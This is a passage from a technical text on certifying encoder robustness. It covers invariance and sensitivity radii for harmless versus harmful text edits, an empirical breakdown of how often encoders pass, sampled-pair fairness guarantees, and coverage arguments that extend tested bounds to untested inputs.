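Suppose three harmless edits move the representation by 0.20, 0.35 and 0.50, and three harmful edits move it by 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80. Then R_inv is 0.50, R_sig is 0.30 and the gap is 0.09 − 0.25 = −0.16, so the text fails. If the harmful list had left out the 0.30 edit, the gap would be 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 and the text would pass. A positive gap means that every listed harmless edit moves the representation less than every listed harmful one.

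Adding an edit to either list can only shrink the gap or leave it unchanged, so an encoder passes more easily when the lists are short. In Koomullil's test on short questions, GPT-5 wrote 25 harmless and 15 harmful edits for each of 209 questions, and three other language models checked them. With narrower lists, the stronger of two encoders did much better than its overall 29.7%, as the table shows.

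| Harmless edits | Harmful edits | Questions with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | swapped name | 96.7% |
| Punctuation, spacing and capitals | negation | 86.5% |
| Paraphrase | swapped name | 84.7% |
| Paraphrase | changed detail, such as a date | 45.0% |

Koomullil made this breakdown after seeing the overall result and treats the high figures as hypotheses for later tests.

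A separate theorem, which uses only R_inv, shows that no listed harmless edit can change the text's cosine similarity to a stored document by more than R_inv. A document that clears a search threshold by more than R_inv therefore stays above it for every listed paraphrase. If R_inv is 0.50 and the threshold is 0.7, no document can clear the threshold by enough, because cosine similarity is at most 1. Finding R_inv also requires encoding every listed paraphrase, so an engineer could instead check directly whether each one changes the answer. The theorem mainly saves work when new documents arrive.

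Koomullil also tested whether R_inv carries over to paraphrases outside the list. He computed it from 70% of the paraphrases and used it to predict which of the remaining 30% would change the top ten search results. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed changes and false alarms, was 0.13 for short questions and no higher than 0.15 for long paragraphs, although nearly all the long paragraphs had a positive gap.

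### From tested pairs to untested ones

Testing a finite number of pairs doesn't constrain the others unless something connects them to the tested pairs. Kim and colleagues studied this problem for Dwork's fairness condition when experts supply distances for only a small random sample of pairs. They note that no sampling method can guarantee the condition for every pair.

They guarantee averages instead. Their method takes many sets of pairs and requires that, in each set, the average difference between predictions exceed the average distance by no more than τ. If the average distance in a set is at most ε, then for any p between 0 and 1, at least a share 1 − p of its pairs satisfies

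|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) + (ε + τ)/p.

With ε = 0.02 and τ = 0.03, the extra term is 0.5 if the guarantee must hold for 90% of pairs, and 5 if it must hold for 99%. Predictions run from −1 to 1, so they can never differ by more than 2, and the 99% guarantee rules nothing out.

If 3,000 random pairs all satisfy a bound, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of random future pairs violate it. That is not enough against an attacker, who can search for violations. A 30-word text with 20 possible synonyms for each word has 174,000 variants that differ from the original in exactly two words. If 0.1% of them violate the bound, the attacker can search for any of 174 violations.

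Two further conditions would extend the test to every pair. One is a proven slope bound L in the input distance. The other is coverage, meaning that every input of interest lies within r of a tested input with the same meaning. Suppose that any two tested inputs with the same meaning have representations at most δ apart. Let x and x′ be new inputs with the same meaning, and let s and s′ be the tested inputs near them. Then

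‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ ≤ ‖E(x) − E(s)‖ + ‖E(s) − E(s′)‖ + ‖E(s′) − E(x′)‖ ≤ δ + 2Lr.

With L = 1, r = 0.05 and δ = 0.2, the limit is 0.3. It also holds for inputs an attacker chooses, as long as they stay within the covered region.

Coverage replaces the nearness premise and is a weaker assumption. Two harmless variants may be far apart, as long as each is close to a tested input. The 12 small balls that covered a one-pixel shift in an earlier section are an example.

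The number of tests grows very quickly with the number of ways an input can change. Placing a tested image within 0.25 per pixel of every possible 28×28 greyscale image would take 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶. Coverage is practical for changes described by a few numbers, such as an angle or a shift. It is also practical for a list short enough to test in full, and then r is zero and the slope bound is unnecessary. Nobody can list every paraphrase of a text or every photograph of an object, so for those changes coverage remains an assumption about meaning that cannot be verified from the slope bound.
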